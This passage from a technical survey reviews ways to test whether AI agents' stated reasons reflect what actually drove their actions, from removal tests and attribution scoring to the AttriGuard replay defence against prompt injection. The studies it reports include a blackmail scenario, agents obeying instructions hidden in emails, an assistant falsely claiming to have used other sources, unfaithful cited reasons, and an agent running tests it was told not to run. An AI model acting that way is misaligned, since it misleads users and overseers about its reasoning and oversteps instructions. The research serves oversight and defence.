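An unnatural change can hide an influence as well as create a false one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) edited models' stated reasoning in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero. When they sampled sentences with the intended meaning from the model at that point in its reasoning, some of these eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. An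 edited tool result should likewise look like something the tool would return.

A different problem is that the context may contain copies of the signal. By the time the agent edits the file, it may have written in its reasoning that the email field is missing, or opened the line of code listed in the trace. If the tester then deletes only the trace, its content is still in the context and the agent makes the same edit. If the tester instead adds a rule for missing addresses to the user's request, this will contradict the agent's earlier note that the rule is unclear.

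The tester can find these copies and change them too, but must then decide by hand what counts as a copy. Alternatively, the tester can return to the step where the trace arrived, replace the trace there and let the agent continue by itself. This captures everything the trace led to, including the agent's own notes, but it also redraws every random choice made since. Shah points out that even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter if the tester redoes it and compares the outcome with the original run, because the decisive later step is also rerun and may come out differently. A placebo that restarts from the same step controls for this because it redraws the later choices too.

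Even a restart does not always remove the content. When Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, the same idea often reappeared later. They had to keep resampling until it no longer appeared, and they measured the idea's resilience by the number of attempts this took.

They also found that an input can still affect a model's answer after it is removed, if the reasoning it influenced remains. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed increasingly long portions of each one after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 answers at each point. The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it tended to give the hinted answer. A tester who deleted the hint but kept the reasoning would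 have underestimated the hint's effect.

### Comparing influence with mention

A removal test covers one signal in one decision. To judge an agent's justifications more generally, a tester can repeat it for many signals and record for each whether it was influential and whether the justification mentioned it. There are four possible outcomes. Suppose that 100 tests give these counts, again invented:

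| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **Influential** | 30 | 20 |
| **Not influential** | 25 | 25 |

The justification matches the test when it mentions an influential signal or leaves out one that had no influence. The 20 influential signals that it leaves out are attribution gaps. The 25 that it mentions without need include plain citation errors, but also signals that support the action perfectly well and just didn't affect it. (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use the same four outcomes to reward a model during training.)

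An older test looks only at the influential signals and asks how many of them the explanation mentions, which here is 30 of 50, or 60%. Siegel and colleagues object that a model could score 100% by repeating its entire input as the explanation, which would tell the reader nothing. They propose the correlation between influence and mention, known as the phi coefficient. If $n_{11}$ counts the signals that were both influential and mentioned, $n_{10}$ those that were only influential, $n_{01}$ those that were only mentioned and $n_{00}$ those that were neither, then

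$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

For the table this gives

$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 25 - 20 \times 25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 55 \times 45}} = \frac{250}{2487} \approx 0.10.$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that the agent mentions all the influential signals and no others, and 0 would mean that its mentions are unrelated to influence. At 0.10, the mentions are nearly useless for identifying influential signals, because the agent mentions 60% of the signals that mattered but also 50% of those that didn't. With only 100 tests, a correlation this small could easily arise by chance.

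Phi has a weakness of its own, which Siegel and colleagues work out in detail. Let $k$ be the number of influential signals divided by the number of non-influential ones, TPR the share of influential signals that the explanation mentions, and FPR the share of non-influential signals that it mentions. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR})}}.$$

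In the table $k$ is 1, but most random changes to an input have no effect on the answer. In one of their datasets, where the task is to pick which of two sentences defies common sense, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. With that mix of signals, an agent that still mentioned 60% of the influential ones and 50% of the others would have a phi of about 0.02 instead of 0.10. When influential signals are rare, phi mostly penalizes unnecessary mentions, so short explanations tend to score better than thorough ones.

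Other scores have the opposite problem and can overstate faithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that counts an example as a failure only if a change flips the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the change. The score is the share of all examples that aren't failures, so if 1.4% of changes flip the answer, a model that never mentions any change scores 98.6%. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the change when the answer flips.

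Siegel and colleagues avoid this problem by asking instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot TPR against FPR for each length and measure the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for uninformative mentions and 1 for perfect ones. The larger, more capable instruction-tuned models scored as more faithful on this measure and the others.

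That result is encouraging, but it comes from short classification questions, which create little incentive for misleading explanations. Some explanations still left out a decisive word. Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground near someone entering a building, and put the probability that the text implied the man was outdoors at 0.2%. Describing the building as "greyish" raised the probability to 93.8%, but the explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so a reader would have had no reason to ask about the building's colour.

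### Legal authorities that models name

Legal reasoning is well suited to testing cited reasons because a court decision is supposed to depend on the law it names. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, questions from four legal benchmarks. They prompted the models to reason step by step, name the statute, precedent or clause they relied on, and then give a verdict. The researchers then swapped the legal authority for an unrelated one, kept the facts of each case the same, and checked whether the verdict changed.

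The researchers made a different swap for each benchmark. For the European Court of Human Rights, they replaced the question of whether the facts violate Article 8 of the convention (private and family life) with one about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). For the US Supreme Court, they changed the area of law that the model had to judge the case by, from criminal procedure to economic activity. For confidentiality agreements, they changed the obligation that the model had to check the contract for. In CaseHOLD, where the model picks which of five statements completes an excerpt from a US court decision, they replaced the name of the cited precedent with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe".

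Each model answered 30 cases per comparison. The results below give the lowest and highest rates among the models. The last column covers cases in which the right verdict differs between the two authorities.

| Benchmark | Verdict changed, original sample | Verdict changed, right answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
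| Confidentiality agreements | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD | 0.0–21.7% | not applicable |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Those figures need not match the rates in the table even for a perfect model, so the gap between them does not measure the extent of unfaithfulness. If a case violates neither Article 8 nor Article 3, then "no violation" is correct both times and the verdict should stay the same. The last column avoids this problem because it covers cases in which a model that answers both questions correctly has to change its verdict.

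The changes in the last column are still far from 100%, which could be due to plain error as well as unfaithful reasoning. If a model answered each question correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would change its verdict in 68% of these cases (64% where it is right both times and 4% where it is wrong both times). On the human rights cases, accuracy in the original sample ranged from 48.1% to 88.9%, and the least accurate model changed its verdict in only 21.4% of the cases in the last column. Part of the shortfall is therefore probably plain error, but the study does not separate this from unfaithful reasoning.

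In CaseHOLD, however, changing the precedent's name does not change the correct choice, so a model should keep its answer. The surrounding excerpt may well contain enough information to make that choice. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their test whether the models ignored the precedent or got the same information from elsewhere. This is another case of the problem of two sufficient signals.

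The study ran two controls on five of the models. The first reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning. This altered the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, and the swap altered more for every model, which is good evidence that the swap's effect wasn't only due to the change in wording. The second control replaced the authority with one that has no legal standing. For two of the five models, this changed more verdicts on the human rights cases than the real swap did, for example 51.7% against 31.0% for Qwen3-14B. However, this control is a poor placebo because half of the cases in the sample did involve a violation, and a model should change its verdict in those cases when the article doesn't exist.

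Swapping Article 8 for Article 3 raises a more basic difficulty because it changes the question, not just a reason for the answer. In the export example, the equivalent would be to ask the agent to repair a different function and note that it edits a different file. Sadhu and colleagues also accept that this difficulty is unresolved.

They also inferred which verdict each model leaned toward from its internal state at the end of every sentence. No model settled on a verdict before it first named the authority, but this is weak reassurance because the models usually named it in their opening sentence and had little opportunity to settle earlier. How often a model named the authority again after settling varied from 0% to 100% and did not correspond to how often the swap changed its verdict.

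Comparisons between the models deserve little weight. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict most often on the human rights cases, at 58.6%, but the interval around that rate runs from 41.4% to 75.9%. Of the 30 pairwise comparisons between models on the two court benchmarks, only one remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest rate on the Supreme Court cases (76.7%) but an ordinary rate on the human rights cases (40.0%), and a model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general models.

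The finding about naming does hold up. When the prompt requires the models to name an authority, they nearly always do, whether or not it affects the verdict, so the mention doesn't show whether the authority mattered in a given case. These results don't cover models that cite an authority unprompted.

### Documents that matter without a citation

Removal can also expose influential signals that the answer never mentions. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) look for these in a system that answers a question from ten retrieved documents and cites up to two of them. They remove one document at a time, generate the answer again and score the change, weighting the answer's wording 80% and its list of citations 20%. They then give each document one of four labels: "used", "hallucinated citation" (cited, but with little effect when removed), "uncited influential" or "low influence".

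Their worked example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so it passed the citation check perfectly. But the removal test labelled only one of the two as used. The other was a "hallucinated citation", and seven uncited documents were influential. (The label is unfortunate, since the document exists and supports the answer. Removing it may have had little effect just because another document said something similar.)

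The example is less striking than it looks because the average influence score for the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, meaning that removing almost any document produced an almost entirely different text or set of citations. A small model with 3 billion parameters may phrase its answer differently whenever its input changes, and the test included no placebo to measure this effect. The system also sets its threshold at the median score for each question, so roughly half of the documents will count as influential whatever their scores.

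Faizan and Alharthi also ran the system on 7,405 questions. It answered 53.53% correctly, and its citations matched the benchmark's evidence with an average score of 71.55%. But they switched off the removal test for this run because testing ten documents takes about 11 passes through the model per question. The large run therefore did not measure influence, and the evidence for a gap between citation and influence comes from the one example.

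The method can also miss an influence. It generates a single answer with randomness turned off, so the model always picks its most likely next word. If removing a document lowers the probability of that word from 90% to 60%, the answer stays the same and the document appears to have had no effect. Sampling repeatedly with randomness on, or reading the probabilities directly, would reveal the difference.

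### Replay as a safeguard

Some developers use replay while an agent is running to decide whether to allow an action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or other material it reads. It doesn't ask the agent to explain the action, because an agent influenced by such instructions could give a legitimate-sounding reason for following them.

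When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard runs the same model again on a second version of the context. The user's request and the agent's past actions stay the same, but another model has rewritten the tool results to keep their facts and remove their commanding tone. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the agent proposes an equivalent call again, the software carries it out. Otherwise, it blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

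The quantity that He and colleagues would like to measure is

$$\log p(a) - \log p_0(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of the call with the original tool results and $p_0(a)$ its probability with the rewritten ones. If a call became as much rarer as the edit did without the exception trace, from 90% to 25%, this would be about 1.3 (with natural logarithms). Since companies often don't reveal these probabilities, AttriGuard makes do with checking whether the call reappears in one replay.

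The method had to solve two problems that arise in any replay. When the second version of the agent ran freely from the start, small differences in planning added up until its calls no longer matched the original ones. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents this. The software also needs a rule for what counts as the same action, because an agent may word an email slightly differently each time. It compares the name of the tool and then the details of the call. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, requiring an exact match instead lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 70.59% to 64.71%.

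AttriGuard blocked every fixed attack tested on four models, but attackers who could adapt to the defence sometimes succeeded. When not under attack, a Gemini 2.5 agent completed more of its tasks with AttriGuard (67.39%) than without it (57.61%), while a Llama 3.3 agent completed fewer (54.35% with it and 59.78% without). AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, for example from 11.48 to 32.40 seconds for Gemini, and doubled the amount of text the Llama model processed.

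The replay detects only some of the ways a tool result can trigger an action. If AttriGuard rewrote the exception trace in the export example, the trace would still report that the email entry was missing. The agent would probably propose the same edit, and AttriGuard would allow it, even if the agent would never have made the edit without the trace. Allowing the edit is sensible for a safeguard, since agents are supposed to act on facts they discover.

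A single replay is also a noisy test. On travel-planning tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, the Llama agent completed roughly 20% fewer tasks with AttriGuard. He and colleagues attribute this to the model's instability over long runs. The model often proposed a different call in the replay even without any tampering, so AttriGuard blocked the original call as suspicious. More replays per step would make such mistakes rarer, but each one adds a model call before the agent can act.

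## Ranking the parts of the context behind an action

A removal test starts with a signal that somebody already suspects, usually because the agent cited it. If the agent gave no reason, or gave one that failed the test, the trigger could be anywhere in a context with dozens of entries. Attribution methods score each part of the context by its contribution to the action, and the highest-scoring parts become the candidates.

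Most of these methods work on the recorded text of the action, without generating a new action. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an action's tokens gives the probability of the whole action. The methods mostly use the logarithm of that probability, called the log-probability, which is negative and gets closer to zero as the action becomes more likely. Computing it takes one pass through the model, while a removal test might sample 20 runs. But the log-probability applies only to the exact wording, so an edit that does the same thing in slightly different code counts as a different action.

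### Deleting the parts one at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each part in turn and records how far the log-probability of the action falls:

$$\text{LOO}(s) = \log p(a \mid c) - \log p(a \mid c \text{ without } s).$$

Scoring a context with 30 entries takes 31 passes, one for the full context and one for each deletion. Because each deletion removes only one entry, a signal scores near zero if another entry carries the same information.

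*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes finding what led a model to write something (contributive attribution) from finding what supports it (corroborative attribution), which correspond to influential and supporting signals. The paper's method is contributive. It repeatedly deletes about half the sentences in the context at random and records the probability $p$ of the original response. After a few dozen deletions, it fits a linear formula that predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from which sentences were present, and each sentence's weight is its score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of sentences usually matter to a given statement. In one of their examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

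Random deletion handles redundant signals better. In the earlier case, either the exception trace or the user's mention of the export file was enough to produce the edit. The user's mention is missing from half of the random contexts, and in those the edit depends on the trace, and vice versa, so both signals get a positive weight. But a linear formula cannot express "either one is enough". It would predict that deleting the trace alone has half the effect of deleting both, when it actually has almost none.

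Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that fitted formulas of this kind aren't guaranteed to be accurate when parts of the context interact. They give an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of model evaluations it needs grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the length of the context. The guarantee assumes that the joint effects of masking several parts shrink quickly as the number of parts grows. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the expression is about 215, ignoring a constant factor, so the saving matters for contexts with thousands of separately scored tokens but hardly at all for a log with 30 entries. The algorithm also doesn't help with redundant signals.

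The second copy of a signal can also be in what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage stating that a certain function works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage changes nothing. They ranked passages with four attribution methods, trained Llama 3 8B on some of the material, and ranked the same passages again. The old and new rankings agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues treat a near-zero score for a supporting passage as a failure. For someone looking for the trigger, though, it may be the right answer, because a passage that repeats something the model learned in training may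 make no difference to what the model does.

### Revealing the run step by step

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use the order in which an agent receives its information. They divide the run into components, each of which is one observation or one action: a user message, a thought, a tool call, a tool result or a retrieved memory. They then show the model the run one component at a time and compute the log-probability of the final action $a$ after each:

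$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The gain $g_i$ is the amount by which component $C_i$ raises the log-probability when it first appears. The component with the largest gain is the main candidate.

The table applies this to the export edit, using invented values. In the second version of the run, the user had already pasted the exception trace into the request.

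| Revealed so far | Log-probability | Gain | Log-probability, trace already quoted | Gain, trace already quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −22 | | −22 | |
| User's request | −14 | 8 | −5 | 17 |
| File list | −13 | 1 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
| Exception trace | −4 | 9 | −4 | 0.5 |

In the first version, the trace has the largest gain, 9, which makes the edit about 8,100 times more likely ($e^9$). The file list makes it less than three times more likely. The final log-probability of −4 is a probability of only about 2%, which is normal for an exact piece of code that the agent could have written in many ways.

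In the second version, the agent runs the same test, gets the same trace and makes the same edit, but the trace's gain falls from 9 to 0.5. The gains always add up to the total rise, here 18, so when two components carry the same information, the gain goes to the earlier one. Leave-one-out would give both copies a score near zero. The gain is arguably more accurate here, because the error message did lead to the edit and the agent first saw it in the request.

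Crediting the first arrival can also mislead. In the original example, the folder listing led the agent to choose the export file. But when the listing arrives, the agent has no reason yet to make a repair, so the listing's gain may be small. The trace arrives later, completes the combination, and gets the credit for both.

### Narrowing a step down to a sentence

The second stage of the method scores the sentences inside a component with a high gain. Qian and colleagues compute two quantities for each sentence $s$, where $c$ is the context up to and including that component:

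$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid c) - \log p(a \mid c \text{ without } s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid c)$$

Drop, the leave-one-out score, measures whether the action depends on the sentence. Hold measures whether the sentence is enough by itself to produce the action. Hold is normally negative, because a single sentence without the request or the rest of the run rarely makes a specific edit likely. The method adds the two scores and ranks the sentences by the total.

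For the exception trace, the scores might look like this (again invented, with the full context at −4):

| Line of the test output | Log-probability without it | Log-probability with it alone | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `KeyError: 'email'` | −11 | −9 | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| Location of the crash in the export file | −6 | −12 | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| Warning about the outdated library | −4 | −20 | 0 | −16 | −16 |

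The full-context term cancels in the sum. The total is $\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid c \text{ without } s)$, so the method compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. A redundant sentence can therefore score well for what it does by itself, which leave-one-out does not allow. But a prompt that consists of one line of error output is a very unnatural context for an agent, and the model's probabilities there may be poor evidence of how it used the line in the actual run.

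### When the agent's own words take the credit

Many agents write a thought before they act. Suppose the export agent reads the trace and writes that it will make the export file tolerate a missing email field. The thought nearly determines the edit, so it may raise the edit's log-probability more than the trace did. Leave-one-out has a similar problem, because deleting the trace changes little while the thought is still in the context.

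This happened in some of Qian and colleagues' own cases. In one, a delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage after the user reported heavy rain. The highest score went to the step where the agent updated its memory with the weather and risk level, not to the user's report. In another, a fitness agent recommended gentle exercises to a user who had injured a knee. The highest-scoring component was the agent's earlier reply changing the training plan, not the message about the injury.

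These rankings may be right. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that, in a simple grid world, edits to an agent's written reasoning strongly shifted which action it preferred. But "it edited the file because it had decided to" does not explain what prompted the decision.

The natural remedy is to ask the same question about the thought. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) automates this with software that finds up to three earlier turns that best explain a chosen piece of text. If a turn is a message from the user or the system, the software stops there. If it is a tool result, the software goes to the tool call that requested it. If the agent wrote the turn, the software searches in the same way for what explains it.

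In one example, an airline agent tells a user that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single round of attribution picked out the tool result that confirmed the cancellation, but that result doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the search traced the claim back through the agent's earlier judgement that the user was eligible to the user's message giving a health reason for cancelling. For two methods that use the model's attention weights (internal numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones), repeating the search on recorded customer-service runs raised the average share of original sources found from 18% to 87%.

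Language models generated the reference graphs behind these figures, and Tang and colleagues state that the scores measure agreement with those graphs, not with the causes inside the model. The repeated search can also drift off course, because after the first step it explains an entire earlier turn, including any parts unrelated to the final action. If the export agent's thought also discussed column headings, the search might trace what led to that discussion instead.

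### Eight runs and five annotators

Qian and colleagues want to explain actions that succeed as well as those that fail. In their example, a user asks a customer-service agent about a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund instead. No tool returns an error and the user may be delighted, so a search for failures would find nothing. A stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings led the agent to issue this one.

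The refund case is an illustration, and their experiments cover eight other runs. They designed seven of these themselves and took one from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct acted as the agent in all eight and also computed the scores. Half of the runs show ordinary good behaviour. The other half include an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email, and a research assistant that writes a training manual about a report it could not find. The assistant claimed to have used alternative sources, but the user's description of the report received the highest scores. Attribution could expose this sort of mismatch between a stated reason and a likely cause.

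To compare ways of scoring sentences, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. Only sentences that all five marked counted as correct.

| Method | Correct sentence ranked first | Correct sentence in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and hold | 93.75% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81.25% | 93.75% |
| ContextCite | 81.25% | 93.75% |

The percentages fit 15 out of 16 for drop and hold and 13 out of 16 for the other two, so the whole advantage could come from two items. The comparison also doesn't test the gain, because it starts from components that the first stage had already selected.

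A larger sample would not fix the more basic problem that the correct answers are human judgements about what looks important. Nobody removed the marked sentences and sampled the agent again to see whether its behaviour changed. The test therefore scores attributions on what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. If a sentence influenced the agent for no good reason, such as a file's position in a listing, it is unlikely to get five votes.

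### Several questions about one action

A single ranking also assumes that an action has one explanation. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the user's confirmation explain why the agent called the cancellation tool, while an earlier message from the user explains which reservation number it entered. All three would score highly in a general ranking, which would not show what each one explains.

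Liu and colleagues therefore have the auditor ask a specific question of one of four kinds: which policy governed the action, where one of its parameters came from, which earlier failure led to it, or which earlier material led to an unsafe action. The answer consists of a source (where the relevant basis first took effect) and the later steps that carried it forward. For the export edit, an auditor might ask where the agent got the field name `email`, and the source would be the exception trace.

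The method is for agents whose internals the auditor cannot reach, so it reads the log with a proxy model, a small open model that stands in for the agent's own. It first turns the question into a contrast action. For a question about a parameter, the contrast is an alternative action that doesn't commit to that parameter. For a question about policy, it is to hold off and continue satisfying whatever the policy requires first. The proxy reads the run up to the action and then a choice between two options, A and B, one of which is the real action and the other the contrast. If $M$ is the proxy's log-odds for choosing the real action, the method averages over both orders of the options, so that a preference for the letter A cancels out:

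$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_{\text{real action as A}} + M_{\text{real action as B}}\right).$$

Next, it measures how sensitive $J$ is to each token in the run. A model represents a token as a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, and the gradient of $J$ gives the effect of a tiny change in each of those numbers. Adding up the absolute sizes gives the token's score:

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1.$$

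A single backward pass computes these scores for all tokens at once. The whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with an average of 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite in Liu and colleagues' tests. But deleting a token is a larger change than the tiny changes a gradient describes, and Liaw and colleagues warn that such approximations can underestimate the effect of a deletion.

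Gradients also tend to pick out formatting and other generic text. Liu and colleagues correct for this with a relevance weight. $R_i$ is the cosine similarity between the token's embedding and the average embedding of the main words in the auditor's question, and the adjusted score is

$$w_i = a_i \exp(R_i / \tau).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much relevance affects a token's weight. A token with a similarity of 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight of a token with a similarity of 0 when $\tau = 0.1$, the value chosen for two of the three proxies, but only 1.35 times the weight when $\tau = 1$, the value chosen for the third. To score a whole step, the method adds up its tokens' scores and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't rank higher merely because they are long.

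The complete system runs three proxies with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. If all three rank the same step first, the system returns that step. Otherwise, a model with 4 billion parameters chooses among the steps that at least one proxy ranked in its top three. The three proxies agreed on 38% of the questions and were right in 77% of those cases.

### Results on A3Bench

Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about recorded runs. The runs come from simulated customer service and from AgentDojo, a test suite in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. A language model proposed the correct sources, and people reviewed them. For 17.6% of the answers, at least one reviewer flagged the answer, and Liu and colleagues found that a different source was also plausible in all of these cases.

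On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models that simply read the log and answered, managed 60.4%. The 95% intervals overlap (61.2–67.8% and 57.3–63.6%), and the lead shrinks from 4 points to 2.5 on the questions that no reviewer had flagged. The overall figures also hide large differences in both directions:

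| Question | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where a parameter came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which failure led to it | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Which material led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

In 73% of its mistakes on parameters, the system chose a later mention of the right information. For example, a shop's agent found a customer's postcode in an old order, used it to redirect another order and then entered it in the customer's account. The system traced the postcode in the account to the redirected order instead of the old one. This is much like ranking a thought above the exception trace, since the gradient and the relevance weight can both be higher for a copy than for the original.

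Liu and colleagues also tested whether the question affects the ranking by changing only the question while keeping the run and the action fixed. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal rank of the original question's source (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on). Over 40 runs, the average score was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.355 with a question about a different aspect. The question about a different aspect scored 0.695 when judged against its own correct source. So the ranking follows the question. This was also true when both questions were about parameters of the same action, though the ranking was less accurate (0.515 for the original question and 0.180 for the mismatched one).

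One of the methods they compare against, PrefixDelta, is Qian and colleagues' gain under another name. With the three proxies, it ranked the correct source first for only 25.9%, 6.5% and 0.1% of the questions, compared with 32% to 45% for leave-one-out. This is not a fair test of the gain as Qian and colleagues used it, because they computed it with the 70-billion-parameter model that had acted, while PrefixDelta used small proxies. PrefixDelta also didn't take the auditor's question as input, so it produced the same ranking for every question about an action, even when the questions had different answers.

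Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the basis of an action in the visible record and does not identify causes inside the model that acted. In one of their experiments, on runs by Qwen3.5-9B, a 2-billion-parameter proxy found the labelled sources more reliably than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, even though the proxy was much worse at reproducing the agent's actions. If the labels captured what had influenced the agent, its own model should have had an advantage. The benchmark seems to reward a good reading of the log, as do the checks that follow pointers between a log's entries.

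### Gains and deletions on 1,351 runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the gain and leave-one-out on a larger scale. Its benchmark contains 1,351 runs from AgentDojo and two parts of Agent3Sigma, a security benchmark with longer interactions. In each run, one component is labelled as the root cause of a target action, which is a step towards the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. Language models helped to produce the labels, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other plausible explanations.

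The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first, for the 1,349 runs they evaluated.

| Target action | Runs | Gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step towards the user's task | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 1,349 | 36.9% | 53.7% |

Leave-one-out is better overall, but the gain is better for steps towards the user's task. This is probably because such steps are often caused by the user's request, which comes early. By the time the agent acts, its later tool calls and messages have repeated much of the request, so deleting the request has little effect, while the gain gives it credit because it came first. The results by distance fit this explanation. In 117 of these runs, the cause came immediately before the action, and both methods were always right because there was almost nothing else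 to choose from. In the other 292, the gain found the cause 46.9% of the time and leave-one-out only 12.0%. Leave-one-out's accuracy also fell with distance on refusals, from 94.6% when the cause came immediately before the refusal to 44.6% when something came between them.

For some unsafe actions, the labels also include a chain of contributing steps. Leave-one-out was better at finding the steps through which the agent carried out the action, which tend to come late. In both parts of Agent3Sigma, the gain was better at finding the steps through which the attacker's influence spread. In 30 runs on AgentDojo, though, it placed none of those steps in its top three.

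The gain's result on refusals is better than its first-place rate suggests, because it usually ranked the cause second. When the cause came immediately before the refusal, the gain ranked it first in only 18.0% of runs, but the average reciprocal rank was 0.554. The cause's reciprocal rank must therefore have averaged 0.46 in the remaining runs, close to the 0.5 for second place. Some other component must have regularly ranked first. A likely candidate is the user's opening message, because it establishes what the conversation is about and so makes almost any later reply more probable. In the export example, the request had a gain of 8 for much the same reason, just behind the trace's 9.

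A cause ranked second is still easy to find by running removal tests after the ranking. There are only seven ways to remove one or more of three candidates, so testing each way 20 times takes 140 runs, far fewer than testing every pair of entries in the log.

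## Error traces and missing requirements in coding agents

The export agent cited an exception trace for its edit and a missing requirement for its question. Coding agents routinely encounter both kinds of signal. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on whether agents detect these signals and whether the signals change what agents do, but very little on whether agents accurately report the role the signals played.

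### Edits that follow a test run

SWE-bench is a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and hidden tests determine whether its repair works. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 public logs of agents working on SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task, so agents do look for error output.

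They then gave 200 of the tasks to three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When the agents could run code freely, Claude Code changed the code after a test run in 67.5% of tasks and Codex in 31.0%, or 49.2% for the two commercial agents together. OpenCode did so in 45.6%.

These figures record only the order of events, so they don't measure the share of tasks in which test output led to an edit. They include edits that followed a passing test and edits that the agent would have made whatever the test had shown, such as the second half of a change it had planned from the start. They also include first edits. Claude Code made just one edit in 54% of tasks, so in at least 21.5% of tasks (67.5 + 54 − 100) its only edit came after a run, presumably one that reproduced the bug, as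 in the export example.

Lin and colleagues also ran the same tasks with almost no test output available. Claude Code then needed more than one edit in 34% of tasks, compared with 46% when it could test freely, so test output may explain some of its extra edits but not all of them. For Codex, the shares were 42% without test runs and 39.5% with them, so there is no sign that testing made it revise more often.

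### Taking the test runs away

These comparisons come from an experiment with five conditions and 3,000 repair attempts. In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. Claude Code still tried to run them about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of those runs returned a usable pass or fail. When it could run code freely, it got about five usable results per task. Two other conditions allowed one and three test runs, and the last allowed any number but reminded the agent that each had a cost. The table gives the percentage of tasks repaired, using 100 tasks from each of two versions of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified.

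| | No test runs | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost reminder | Free execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
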